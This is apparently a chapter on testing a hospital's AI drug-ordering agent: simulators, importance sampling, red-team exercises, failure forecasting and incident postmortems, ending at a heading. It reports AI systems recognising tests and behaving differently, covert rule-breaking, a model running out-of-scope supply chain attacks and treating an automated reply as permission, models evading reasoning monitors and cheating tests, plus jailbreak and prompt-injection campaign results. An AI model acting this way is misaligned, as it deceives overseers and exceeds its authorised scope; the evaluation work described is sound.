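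Mock tools replace the software the agent would use on the ward. They accept the same commands as the hospital's ordering system but change only a test database. Developers can install a copy of the real software or have a language model write the response a tool would probably give. Using a language model is cheaper and more flexible, but its responses may contradict each other. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used a language model in this way to study whether coding assistants would sabotage safety research. According to AI Tech Connect, a technology site, the study had 270 scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 simulated the tools' responses, and AISI rewrote eight real research codebases to look like internal Anthropic projects.

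Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network running real software that AISI built with help from the security company SpecterOps. An agent started on one machine without login details for the company's systems and had to gain control of the Windows computers in the research department. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, 300,000 runs would cost about $50 million, so the rule of three is practical only for much shorter tasks, such as placing a medication order.

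Replayed traffic gives the testers real cases, as varied and untidy as the hospital's own work. They take last year's records, remove the patients' identities, stop each record just before someone placed an order, and ask the agent what to order. But a record doesn't show what would have happened after a different order. If the agent asks for a blood test that nobody ordered at the time, the testers have to invent a result or end the case.

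The grader decides whether each order was a serious error. Where two pharmacists have already agreed on the right dose, a conventional program can compare it with the order in the test database. Other cases may need a pharmacist or a language model as judge, and the judges in the studies of behaviour documents often disagreed. If the grader misses one serious error in ten, the same statistical claim needs about 333,000 tests instead of 300,000. Testers can estimate the miss rate by planting known errors. If the grader catches all of 100 planted errors, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3% on its miss rate.

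The grader should also examine how the agent reached its result. The hospital's agent might find the pharmacists' answers in the test database and copy them. In July 2026 AISI announced that it had found cheating in all its tests of hacking ability. AISI also found that raising an agent's computing limit changes its measured capability, so the hospital should set the same limit in the simulation as on the ward.

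### Testing rare patients more often

Suppose the testers expect most of the agent's serious errors to involve patients with failing kidneys. These patients account for 2% of real orders, so a random sample of 20,000 test orders would include only about 400 for them. If the agent made serious errors on 6 in 10,000 such orders, the testers would have a 79% chance of seeing none of these errors in the sample.

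With importance sampling, the testers deliberately choose more of the cases where they expect failures and then correct for the choice. Let *p*(*x*) be how often a case of type *x* occurs in real use and *q*(*x*) how often it occurs in the tests. Each test *i* gets the weight *w*ᵢ = *p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ), and *f*ᵢ is 1 if the test fails and 0 if it doesn't. The estimated failure rate in real use is

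(1/*n*) × Σ *w*ᵢ*f*ᵢ

The testers make kidney patients 50% of the 20,000 test orders, so each of these orders has a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04. If the agent makes six serious errors on them and none on other patients, the estimated rate is 6 × 0.04/20,000, or 1.2 per 100,000 orders, slightly above the hospital's limit. With only six errors, though, kidney patients' contribution to the rate could plausibly be from 0.4 to 2.6 per 100,000.

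The other patients are a bigger source of uncertainty. Each of their orders has the weight 0.98/0.5 = 1.96, so one serious error among them would add almost 10 per 100,000 to the estimate. By the rule of three, 10,000 orders without an error are still consistent with up to 29 per 100,000. Importance sampling has revealed a problem with kidney patients with relatively few tests, but to show that the agent is safe for everyone else, the hospital still needs either hundreds of thousands of tests or an independent reason to believe that errors on those patients are very rare.

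The weights also have to be right. If kidney patients actually account for 3% of orders, the same six errors imply a rate of 1.8 per 100,000. The hospital can take the share from its own records, but it should check it again when it opens a new ward or admits different patients.

### Checking the simulator

A simulator is software and can have errors of its own, which can make the agent look better or worse than it is. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, statistical testing is valid only if the test equipment reproduces the actual environment, the testers know the mix of real cases and sample from it accurately, and the grading is correct.

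The Zero Energy network unintentionally failed to meet the first condition. An error in the router's settings let agents fake connections from inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI also listed deliberate differences from a real company's network. It had turned off one group of Windows protections because they did not work well in the simulation, nobody was watching for intruders, and there were no real users or cloud services. Knowing these differences helps a reader judge what the result means for a particular company, so the hospital should ask for a similar list.

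Engineers who evaluate medical devices already have a procedure for deciding how good a simulator must be. It is set out in V&V 40, a standard for computer models that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published in 2018. Engineers first state the question they want to answer and the exact role the model will play in answering it. They then assess the risk of relying on the model, which depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. The greater the risk, the stronger the evidence for the model must be. This evidence covers whether the software calculates correctly, whether its results match real-world observations, and whether those observations are relevant to the planned use.

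V&V 40 was written with physical models in mind, such as models of the stresses in an implant, but its steps also suit the hospital's simulator. The question is whether version 3.2 of the agent stays within the error limit on the adult wards. A wrong decision could kill someone, and the simulation has a high influence on that decision if it replaces most of a ward trial. The hospital would then need far more than a few realistic-looking examples to show that the simulator is adequate. If pharmacists checked every order, the hospital could accept a cruder simulator.

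The hospital can compare the simulator with the ward by running the agent in shadow mode, in which it reads live records and proposes orders that nobody carries out. A few weeks of this could measure the rate of minor errors, such as a dose rounded the wrong way, but serious errors are too rare to measure in that time. If the agent makes 15 minor errors per 10,000 orders in the simulation and 40 in shadow mode, the simulation leaves out something that causes errors. Similar rates would be encouraging, though serious errors may have different causes.

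In shadow mode, nobody carries out the agent's orders, so the test can't show how the agent would handle their consequences, such as a patient whose blood pressure falls after the first dose.

Situations missing from a simulator can matter more than inaccurate ones. Suppose the simulator has no case in which the ordering software goes down halfway through an order. If this happens in one real order in 1,000 and the agent then makes a serious error 2% of the time, these cases alone add 2 serious errors per 100,000 orders, twice the hospital's limit. The simulation would not reveal this problem even if the agent handled 300,000 simulated orders perfectly.

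### Models that recognise a test

Even an accurate simulator can give misleading results if the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test. Recognising a test is called evaluation awareness, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports evidence of it inside six models. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to distinguish test prompts from prompts typical of deployment. In every model, the best probe rated a random test prompt as more test-like than a random deployment prompt over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

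A probe for evaluation awareness might only be detecting that test questions are tidier than ordinary ones. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models from seven families, tested this possibility by rewriting the prompts and still found the signal. Changing the models' internal activity could also strengthen or weaken the signal. But a model that carries such a signal does not necessarily act on it.

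*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published in September 2025 by OpenAI and the testing company Apollo Research, evaluates a method for training models not to break rules covertly. In the tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4% after the training. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested, and further experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

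Later work found a weaker connection. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews several studies. In one, Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models' statements about being tested had little effect on what the models did. In another, Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are abilities that vary independently. The results need not conflict, because the studies used different models and looked at different behaviour. But the hospital cannot assume that a finding about one model applies to its own agent.

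Written reasoning is also an incomplete measure of whether a model recognises a test. OpenAI found that models in its GPT-6 Astra class could evade programs monitoring their reasoning when testers instructed them to. A model might also recognise a test without writing anything about it. The number of times models write that they are being tested is therefore better treated as a minimum for how often they recognise a test.

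AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 show how hard simulation results can be to interpret. AISI placed the model in a simulated security exercise to see whether it would attack software outside the permitted scope. OpenAI's filters, which normally block hacking, were off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), in 29.2% of runs Astra completed a supply chain attack, meaning that it planted harmful code in software that other people use. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra still did so occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

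Astra often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when its own reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. A real supervisor might have said no. AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation of its results, since Astra may have behaved differently after noticing signs that the environment was artificial. AISI thought the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation. A model could also mistake the real world for a simulation. AISI disclosed that agents in another of its tests acted on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. It was unclear how far the model had recognised that its targets were real people, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

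A different simulation ranked the same two models in the opposite order. Socket, a software security company, reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour 34 times across 54,218 simulated tasks, compared with 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's flagged behaviour included changing a script to get around a safeguard. Both rankings can be right, because AISI studied a situation that invites one kind of attack and the other simulation covered a much larger set of tasks. The hospital can't use either result to work out how often Astra would misbehave on a ward. Six days after releasing the model, OpenAI added a similar caution to the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which states that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

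Evaluation awareness can also invalidate the bound given by the rule of three. Suppose the hospital's agent recognises 90% of the simulated orders as tests and makes no errors on those. Then only 30,000 of the 300,000 tests are informative about its ordinary behaviour, and the upper bound rises to 10 serious errors per 100,000 orders. If it recognises all of them, the simulation gives no bound. This worst case assumes that recognised tests reveal nothing about ordinary behaviour, which is probably too pessimistic for dosing mistakes. An agent that does not know how a drug affects the kidneys will not learn it by noticing a test. The concern is greater for errors of care, such as failing to open the latest laboratory result, and for deliberate conduct, such as getting around a restriction to finish a task.

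*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intend) because the model appeared to recognise the test. For a buyer, this refusal is more useful than a good score with the same doubt hidden in an appendix.

### Making tests more realistic

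Developers and testers try to keep models from recognising tests mainly by using real material. AISI's study of research sabotage used real codebases for this reason, and its tests of Astra drew on information from earlier incidents. According to Nexairi, a technology site, the models in the sabotage study could not reliably distinguish its scenarios from real deployment, and AISI found no confirmed case of sabotage. If the 270 scenarios were independent, the sabotage rate could still be as high as about 1%, by the rule of three. AISI's method may well have made the tests harder to recognise, but that does not establish that models behave in them as they do in real use.

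Testers also try to remove clues from the test environment, which is difficult. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. A simulated ward has many clues too. For example, the patients may all have arrived on the same day, or no nurse may ever correct a typing mistake.

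A third method changes the model's internal activity during a test so that it behaves as it would with real users. Hua and colleagues showed in 2025 that this can work, using a model they had trained to behave differently when it recognised a test. Because they had trained the model themselves, they knew how it behaved with real users and could check that the adjusted model behaved the same way during tests. Testers of a commercial model don't know this in advance. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which a hospital buying a product over the internet would not normally have.

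In a simpler experiment, the hospital runs 10,000 orders through two copies of the simulation that differ only in obvious signs of testing, such as a ward named "Sandbox" and patients named "Test 001". If the agent makes fewer minor errors where the signs are present, it is sensitive to them, and the hospital should distrust good results from any simulation that might contain subtler signs. If the error rates are the same, the agent may be ignoring the signs, or it may have recognised both copies as tests. Shadow mode can help distinguish these explanations because the agent reads real patients' records there.

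## Red teams: searching for failures on purpose

A simulation of ordinary orders contains few people trying to deceive the agent, so a red team adds them. Its members look for any situation in which the system fails, typical or not. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. The US National Security Agency began using such teams in the 1980s to probe classified computer systems, and AI companies borrowed the practice from computer security.

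### Planning and running an exercise

The hospital's exercise begins with a threat model, a description of who might make the agent fail, what they want and what they can do. One threat is an outsider who can get a forged referral letter into a patient's record and wants the agent to order a controlled drug. This person can't see the agent's instructions or change the drug table. Another threat, which calls for different attempts, is a nurse with a login who wants to avoid a slow safety check. The hospital and the team use threats like these to write eight goals, each a specific failure to try to cause.

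The scope sets out what the team may attack. For the hospital, this is the language model, the program that enforces the dose limit, the ordering software and the way staff respond to alerts. The scope can also include the rules under which several agents work together. Chen (2026), in *Institutional Red-Teaming*, changed one rule of a simulated game while keeping the models and their task fixed. Three agents had to pay enough into a common fund, and the rule determined which agent was eliminated if they fell short. In 33,924 games with seven models, changing this rule alone shifted the average share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points. In one experiment with GPT-5.1, the poorest agent was eliminated in 22% of games when the rule did not name who would lose and in 81% when it did, although the payoffs were identical. The game is very different from a hospital ward, but if one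 of the hospital's agents orders drugs and another checks the orders, a red team could change the rule for who redoes a rejected order and see whether the checker starts approving more.

The scope must also specify how the team will keep the test away from real systems and who can stop it. When agents in one of its tests acted on the live internet, AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

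Access affects what the team can find. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave UK and US government testers one version representative of the launched model and another that refused fewer hacking requests. With only the launch version, testers may see a refusal and never learn what the model would do if someone got past it. The hospital might give its team only an outsider's access for the first week and then share the agent's instructions, since a real attacker may have months to work them out.

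The hospital can limit the red team's effort by number of attempts, hours of work or amount of computing. AISI tested GPT-5.5's hacking ability with a limit of 50 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt on short tasks and 100 million on simulated networks. According to OpenAI, performance was still improving at those limits. The hospital allows 500 attempts at each of its eight goals, or 4,000 in all.

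The team also needs a stopping rule before it starts. If it only wants to know whether a failure is possible, it can stop at the first success. It then shouldn't estimate the success rate by dividing one by the number of attempts, because lucky early successes make this estimate too high on average. If the true rate is 0.1%, the estimate averages about 0.7%. The hospital wants a rate for each goal, so its team makes all 500 attempts even after it succeeds.

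To score attempts, the team needs a definition of success that leaves little to judgement. For the hospital, an attempt to get the controlled drug ordered succeeds if the order appears in the test database, whatever the agent wrote in its reply. The attack success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. Suppose the team succeeds 12 times, always at the same goal. The overall rate is 0.3%, but the hospital should act on the rate for that goal, which is 2.4%.

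The team reports each successful attempt in enough detail for the supplier to reproduce it. After the supplier repairs the agent, the team repeats the 12 successful attempts and makes 500 new ones with the same goal, because the repair may block only the attacks the supplier has seen. If all 500 fail, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.6% on the success rate for attempts of this kind.

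Retesting a system against known attacks can show that they no longer work, but not how much effort a new attack would take. In OpenAI's campaigns against GPT-5.5's biological safeguards, persistent expert red teamers could get prohibited answers from the model itself, although a separate classifier identified the high-priority attacks. OpenAI reports that the combined safeguards in the final launch configuration blocked the severe attacks that the campaigns had identified and verified. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI repeated attacks from earlier testing and also ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers. In its tests with fixed sets of attacks, half the prompts came from an attacker that had produced no training data for the model. Success against those prompts is better evidence that the model can resist unfamiliar attacks.

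### Experts, competitions and automated search

A few experts can pursue one idea for hours and change course as they learn how a system responds. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute pose as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks, attacks that get past a model's safeguards for a wide range of prohibited requests. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, they had found one for every system they had tested. The institute therefore compared how long an expert took to break each system. An expert broke one in ten minutes by finding and applying a publicly known weakness, but breaking another, released six months later, took over seven hours and required developing a new attack.

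Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the institute, reports jailbreak times of about five hours for biological requests and ten minutes for other harmful content. It also reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A long jailbreak time in one category is therefore poor evidence about another, and the hospital cannot infer from any of these times how hard it would be to obtain a dangerous drug order. Each of the two systems was also evaluated only once, so luck or a different expert could have changed the ratio. The institute measured whether the models complied, and it cautions that compliance does not show whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could use them.

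Public competitions bring in many more people with different ideas. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one held in March and April 2025 by Gray Swan AI, a company that tests AI security. Almost 2,000 participants attacked agents built on 22 models from eight developers, without knowing which model they faced. They tried to make the agents break explicit rules in 44 simulated scenarios, for example by disclosing private data or taking a forbidden action. Prizes totalled $171,800. AI judges scored the attempts, and participants could appeal for a review by experts from AISI.

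Participants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times, or about 3.4%. The competition's average success rate is 12.7% because it is calculated per user session, which can include several attempts. Attacks through third-party material that the agent read had a 27.1% success rate, compared with 5.7% for direct messages. This difference matters to the hospital because its agent constantly reads letters and notes written by other people.

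The competition showed that people could make all of these agents break their rules, but its attack success rates are harder to apply elsewhere. Some prizes rewarded the number of successes, so participants had a reason to reuse attacks that worked. OpenAI's o3 was added late, which may have inflated its rate. Participants also had less reason to appeal when a judge wrongly accepted an attack than when it wrongly rejected one.

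The organisers later applied a stricter judge, selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not taken part. After one attack per scenario, the models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. After ten, most models had done so in nearly all of them. These figures apply to an attacker who already has a collection of proven attacks, which is realistic once such collections circulate. Attacks often worked on several models, especially models from the same developer. If a hospital uses one model to place orders and a related one to check them, the same attack may therefore defeat both.

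More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. When the UK AI Security Institute compared the competition's results with models' scores on a science test, those scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute attributes strong safeguards mainly to the effort companies put into them.

Automated search uses a program, usually another language model, to generate and refine attempts. It is cheap enough to repeat for every new version of a system. OpenAI uses an attacker called GPT-Red both to test its models and to train them to resist attacks. Automated attackers can be powerful as well as cheap. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems. But a program optimises the score its designers give it. If the hospital scores only overdoses, the search is not directed towards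 antibiotics that arrive too late, which a pharmacist on the team might think to check.

### What successes and clean results mean

A confirmed red-team success proves that the system can fail in the version and settings tested, and the supplier can't rebut it by citing thousands of unsuccessful attempts. A clean result shows only that this team did not find a failure with the access it had and the effort it made.

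If every attempt independently has the same probability *p* of success, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success is about 10% over 100 attempts, 63% over 1,000 and 99% over 5,000. A team that makes 100 attempts will therefore probably find nothing, while a team that makes 5,000 attempts on the same agent will almost certainly succeed.

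The formula also helps interpret developers' figures. OpenAI reports that its models' average resistance to malicious instructions in third-party content rose from 96.23% to 99.79% per query with GPT-6 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 100 attempts would have had a 98% chance of succeeding at least once before the improvement and a 19% chance after it. This is substantial progress, but the per-query figure makes the remaining risk from repeated attempts look much smaller than it is. In another test, OpenAI accounts for repeated attempts directly by counting the model as successful only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all *n* attempts.

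Real attempts are not independent, which can raise or lower the risk. One text may work almost every time while a thousand others never do. Someone who finds the effective text by practising on a similar model may then need only one attempt at the hospital, so locking an account after ten suspicious messages would not stop them.

Scores on fixed sets of attacks can also exaggerate a newer model's lead over older ones. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on its hacking-related jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the system card, OpenAI explains that attackers wrote the prompts in its fixed jailbreak sets to defeat earlier models, so those models are expected to score lower.

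Repeating a request many times can reveal failures that a single try misses, even without clever prompting. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 plainly harmful requests to five small open models. They first collected the one answer each model gives to a request when it always picks the likeliest next word. They then collected 10,000 answers to each request, with the wording of the answers varying by chance. The table gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

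| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The ranking also depended on the number of answers per request. With few answers, the larger Llama model responded harmfully to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 it had responded harmfully to more.

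An AI judge decided which of the 10,000 answers to each request were harmful. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have produced a harmful answer. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge's error rate was lower. Even if every flag on that model was wrong, and the errors were spread evenly over the requests, the judge would have wrongly flagged only about two in 100,000 answers. At that rate, false alarms would explain at most 18 percentage points of the other models' results. The large increase for the Llama and Qwen models is therefore probably real.

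None of these rates is an estimate of how many failures the hospital should expect in a year. A red team chooses its attempts because they might work, so its 2.4% success rate describes those attempts and does not mean that 2.4% of real orders will go wrong. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) make the same point about automated red teaming in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. It can reveal where and how a model fails, but not how probable failure is among a defined set of inputs.

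### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate how often a model will fail in use, based on a much smaller test. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, and they tested its Claude models. Their method starts from the elicitation probability, the probability that a fixed request produces the unwanted behaviour each time the model answers it. An ordinary test runs each request once and records a pass or a failure, so two requests can both pass even if one has an elicitation probability of one in a million and the other one in fifty.

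If request *i* has probability *p*ᵢ, the chance of at least one failure over *n* requests is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

This is the earlier formula with a separate probability for each request. Suppose 499,000 of the hospital's yearly orders each have a one in ten million chance of a serious error, and 1,000 unusual orders each have a one in 1,000 chance. The probability of at least one serious error in the year is about 65%, and nearly all of it comes from the unusual orders. A random test of 1,000 orders would include only about two unusual ones.

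The forecast therefore depends on the highest elicitation probabilities, which a small test may not contain. Jones and colleagues measured the elicitation probability of every request in the test and took the ten highest. They fitted a line to these after a logarithmic transformation, then extended it. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one request in *n* exceeds. The method assumes that −log *Q*(*n*) shrinks by the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold.

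Suppose that in the hospital's test, one order in 100 has an error probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has an error probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent falls from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 again gives an exponent of 2.67, or a probability of about 0.2%, for one order in 10,000. For one in 100,000, the exponent is 1.78 and the probability is about 1.7%. The hospital places about five orders a year with an error probability at least that high, and the test may have included none.

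The team tried the method on requests for prohibited information. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted one curve to all the data. The team's method also worked well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down, although answers to such questions may not predict what a model does in open-ended work.

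A factor of ten is a wide margin for the hospital. If the forecast were five serious errors a year, the true figure could be anywhere from one every two years to 50 a year. The method is more useful as a warning that a system with no failures in testing will probably fail in use. It can also help a red team decide how to spend its budget. When Jones and colleagues used it to choose between a cheap attacker model and a better, more expensive one, they chose correctly 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the choice made a large difference.

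The forecasts depend on future requests coming from the same population as the test requests. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model or users who find new uses for it, and their largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many requests as the test. A red team searches directly for failures and can imitate an attacker who adapts. But Jones and colleagues point out that a direct search can also find failures too rare ever to occur in use, or miss common ones by looking in the wrong place. The hospital can use forecasts for ordinary orders and red teaming for deliberate attacks.

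A customer who sees only a model's answers has to repeat each request many times to measure a very small probability. In an experiment of this kind, Jones and colleagues needed 100 to 500 answers per request. Someone who can read the probabilities the model assigns to its next words can calculate the chance of a particular answer in a single pass.

Angell and colleagues reduced the number of answers needed by using importance sampling, the method the hospital's testers used for kidney patients. They sampled answers from a deliberately less safe version of the model and weighted them to correct for the change. This matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and about 500 were enough to estimate a probability near one in 10,000. But making the altered version requires access to the model's internals, so the supplier would have to do it. Angell and colleagues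 also found that innocent rewording of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to what will happen when thousands of people phrase the request their own way.

Eshra and colleagues estimate the probability of a severe failure using only the model's answers. A program draws prompts from a defined source, scores how severe each answer is, keeps the prompts that produced the worst tenth, looks for more prompts with answers at least that severe, and repeats. If the program does this twice and 30% of the final prompts reach the target severity, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%. As few as 200 evaluations were enough in tests on 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The tests looked for extremely long or repetitive answers, which waste computing, and used prompts from an artificial source.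 Eshra and colleagues therefore offer the results for comparing models under the same conditions, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use.

The hospital could try this with fictitious patients, using the ratio of the ordered dose to the correct dose as the severity score. The search works best when small errors lead gradually to large ones. An agent that orders milligrams instead of micrograms multiplies the dose by 1,000 in one step, so a search that follows slightly high doses could miss the error.

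### The dispute over standards

Majumdar and colleagues report that AI red teaming has no agreed scope, structure or assessment criteria. They warn that an exercise is only for show if nobody tracks the findings, fixes the most serious faults and checks the fixes. In their view, most teams focus too much on the model and too little on the people and software around it. Teams usually start after the developer has built the system, when it is too late to ask whether the hospital needs an AI agent for this task. Most tests are in English, and many testers lack training outside their technical field.

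Without standards for red teaming, a developer can choose a narrow scope, hire an inexperienced team for two days and truthfully announce that outsiders red-teamed its product and found no serious fault. Even honest results are hard to compare. The 2025 competition's 27.1% and OpenAI's failure rate of 0.21% both concern attacks through third-party content, but the attackers, tasks and counting methods differ, so a buyer can't use the gap between the two numbers to measure progress.

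Majumdar and colleagues want to keep red teaming as a small part of a larger set of tools, which also includes risk assessment before development, a defending team that works alongside the attackers, and monitoring after release. There is some evidence that it helps in this role. The UK AI Security Institute links the improvement in biological safeguards partly to companies' greater efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks. But the same companies were also adding monitoring and new training methods, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from red teaming.

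The critics' demands partly conflict. Majumdar and colleagues object to the lack of agreed criteria, but they also want open-ended criticism that involves managers, lawyers and ethicists and that questions the system's purpose. A fixed checklist of attacks would make results comparable, but developers would soon train their systems to pass it. It seems better to standardise how teams report their work and let them choose how to search. AISI has published principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse. It has also explored with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre how far the software industry's rules for disclosing security flaws could apply to ways around AI safeguards.

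### What a report must disclose

Suppose the supplier tells the hospital that independent experts red-teamed the agent and found no critical failures. The hospital can't judge this claim, and neither could an insurer that made red teaming a condition of cover, unless the report also gives:

- the version tested and the safeguards that were running (OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests of Astra without its production safeguards, so the scores describe only one layer of protection);
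- the threat model and the scope, including anything the team was not allowed to attack;
- who the testers were, who paid them, and whether any of them knew how a hospital orders drugs;
- their access, hours, attempts and computing limits, and the stopping rule;
- the definition of success, who or what judged it, and how often a check of the judge found errors;
- the attempts and successes for each goal, with the number of attempts before the first success;
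- what the supplier changed afterwards, and whether the retest included new attacks.

The report should also explain how the team chose its attacks. In a 2026 case study, AISI found that the choice of attack strategy can make tests of monitoring programs misleading. A monitor that catches every clumsy attempt may still miss a careful one, and its average detection rate depends on how many of each kind the team included.

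Publishing the attacks could help other people use them, so the supplier has a good reason to keep them confidential. That reason doesn't apply to the number of attempts, the hours spent or the severity of what the team found. An auditor under a confidentiality agreement could check those figures against the team's records.

The hospital should also ask for a list of every red-team exercise on the version it is buying, including any the supplier stopped early. Suppose a typical two-week exercise has a 60% chance of finding a serious failure in the agent. A supplier that commissions five independent exercises then has a 92% chance of receiving at least one clean report.

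## Postmortems: evidence from incidents

Specifications, simulations and red teams produce evidence before a hospital relies on its agent. Once the agent is in use on the wards, its failures also provide evidence. They involve real patients and staff, so the conditions are certain to be realistic. The purpose of a postmortem is to work out what happened and why, which is difficult.

Suppose the agent orders an antibiotic for an elderly woman at three times the right dose, and the drug damages her hearing. The kidneys clear this antibiotic from the body, and a two-hour-old blood test showed that hers were failing. The agent instead used a 40-hour-old test that showed normal kidney function.

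### How an investigation proceeds

The investigators first preserve the patient's record as it stood when the agent placed the order, the model version, the agent's instructions, every command it sent to the ordering software, and any reasoning it wrote down. Much of this soon disappears because staff add to the record and the supplier replaces the model. The hospital therefore has to set up its logging before anything goes wrong, just as airliners carry crash-protected recorders.

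The investigators build a timeline from the records. The laboratory posted the new result at 6:10. The agent placed the order at 8:10, the program that enforces the dose limit approved it within a second, and a nurse gave the drug at 9:00. The laboratory had updated its software the night before, and new kidney results had since appeared under a slightly different name.

The triggering cause is the event that set off the failure, here the agent's use of the old result. Contributing causes made the failure possible or worse. In this case, the name had changed, nobody had told the team that runs the agent, and the dose-limit program read the same outdated result as the agent, so it wasn't an independent check.

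Investigators who stop at the immediate cause of an accident tend to correct too little. In the 2018 crash of a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX, a faulty sensor caused the flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Replacing the sensor would have repaired that aircraft, but the rest of the fleet would still have had software that relied on a single sensor and that the pilots' manuals did not describe.

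Next, the investigators test their explanation of what caused the error. They run the agent 200 times on the patient's record as it was, and 200 times on a copy in which the new result has its old name. If the agent makes the error eight times in the first set and never in the second, the name probably matters. If the name made no difference, all eight errors would fall in the first set less than 0.5% of the time.

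Each correction then needs a named person and a date, and someone has to check later that it worked. Waiting for another serious error is a poor check because such errors are rare. If the hospital normally sees one a year, it would have a 37% chance of a year without one even if the correction did nothing. More common events are more informative. If the agent used an outdated laboratory result ten times in a typical quarter before the correction, and the correction had no effect, the chance of two or fewer such events in a quarter would be only about 0.3%.

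Under international aviation rules, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and is separate from the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines and manufacturers. The NTSB can therefore criticise the regulator as well as the manufacturer, but it can only recommend changes, not require them.

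Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a method for analysing accidents in which no single part broke. Her accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem in which people, programs and organisations each rely on feedback to keep some part of the system within safe limits. CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) applies the model to past accidents. Analysts map the whole control structure, then ask what each controller was responsible for, what information it had, and why its action seemed reasonable at the time.

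In the hospital, the dose-limit program did what its specification required. The laboratory manager had announced the update to every ward, but nobody had put the agent on the list of users of laboratory results. CAST leads the analysts to this omission, which a search for a broken part would probably miss. However, CAST does not measure how much each flaw contributed to the incident. The investigators can replay the agent with a different name for the kidney result, but they have no similar experiment for the agent's absence from the list.

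Replaying an incident may not reproduce an AI system's error. An agent that makes an error on 2% of runs with the same input has about a 36% chance of completing 50 runs without one, so investigators who try 50 times may wrongly rule out the correct cause. The supplier may also have retired the model. If the behaviour came from training, no line of code contains the fault, and the most direct test is to train another model without the suspected cause, which can be very expensive.

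### The over-flattering GPT-4o update

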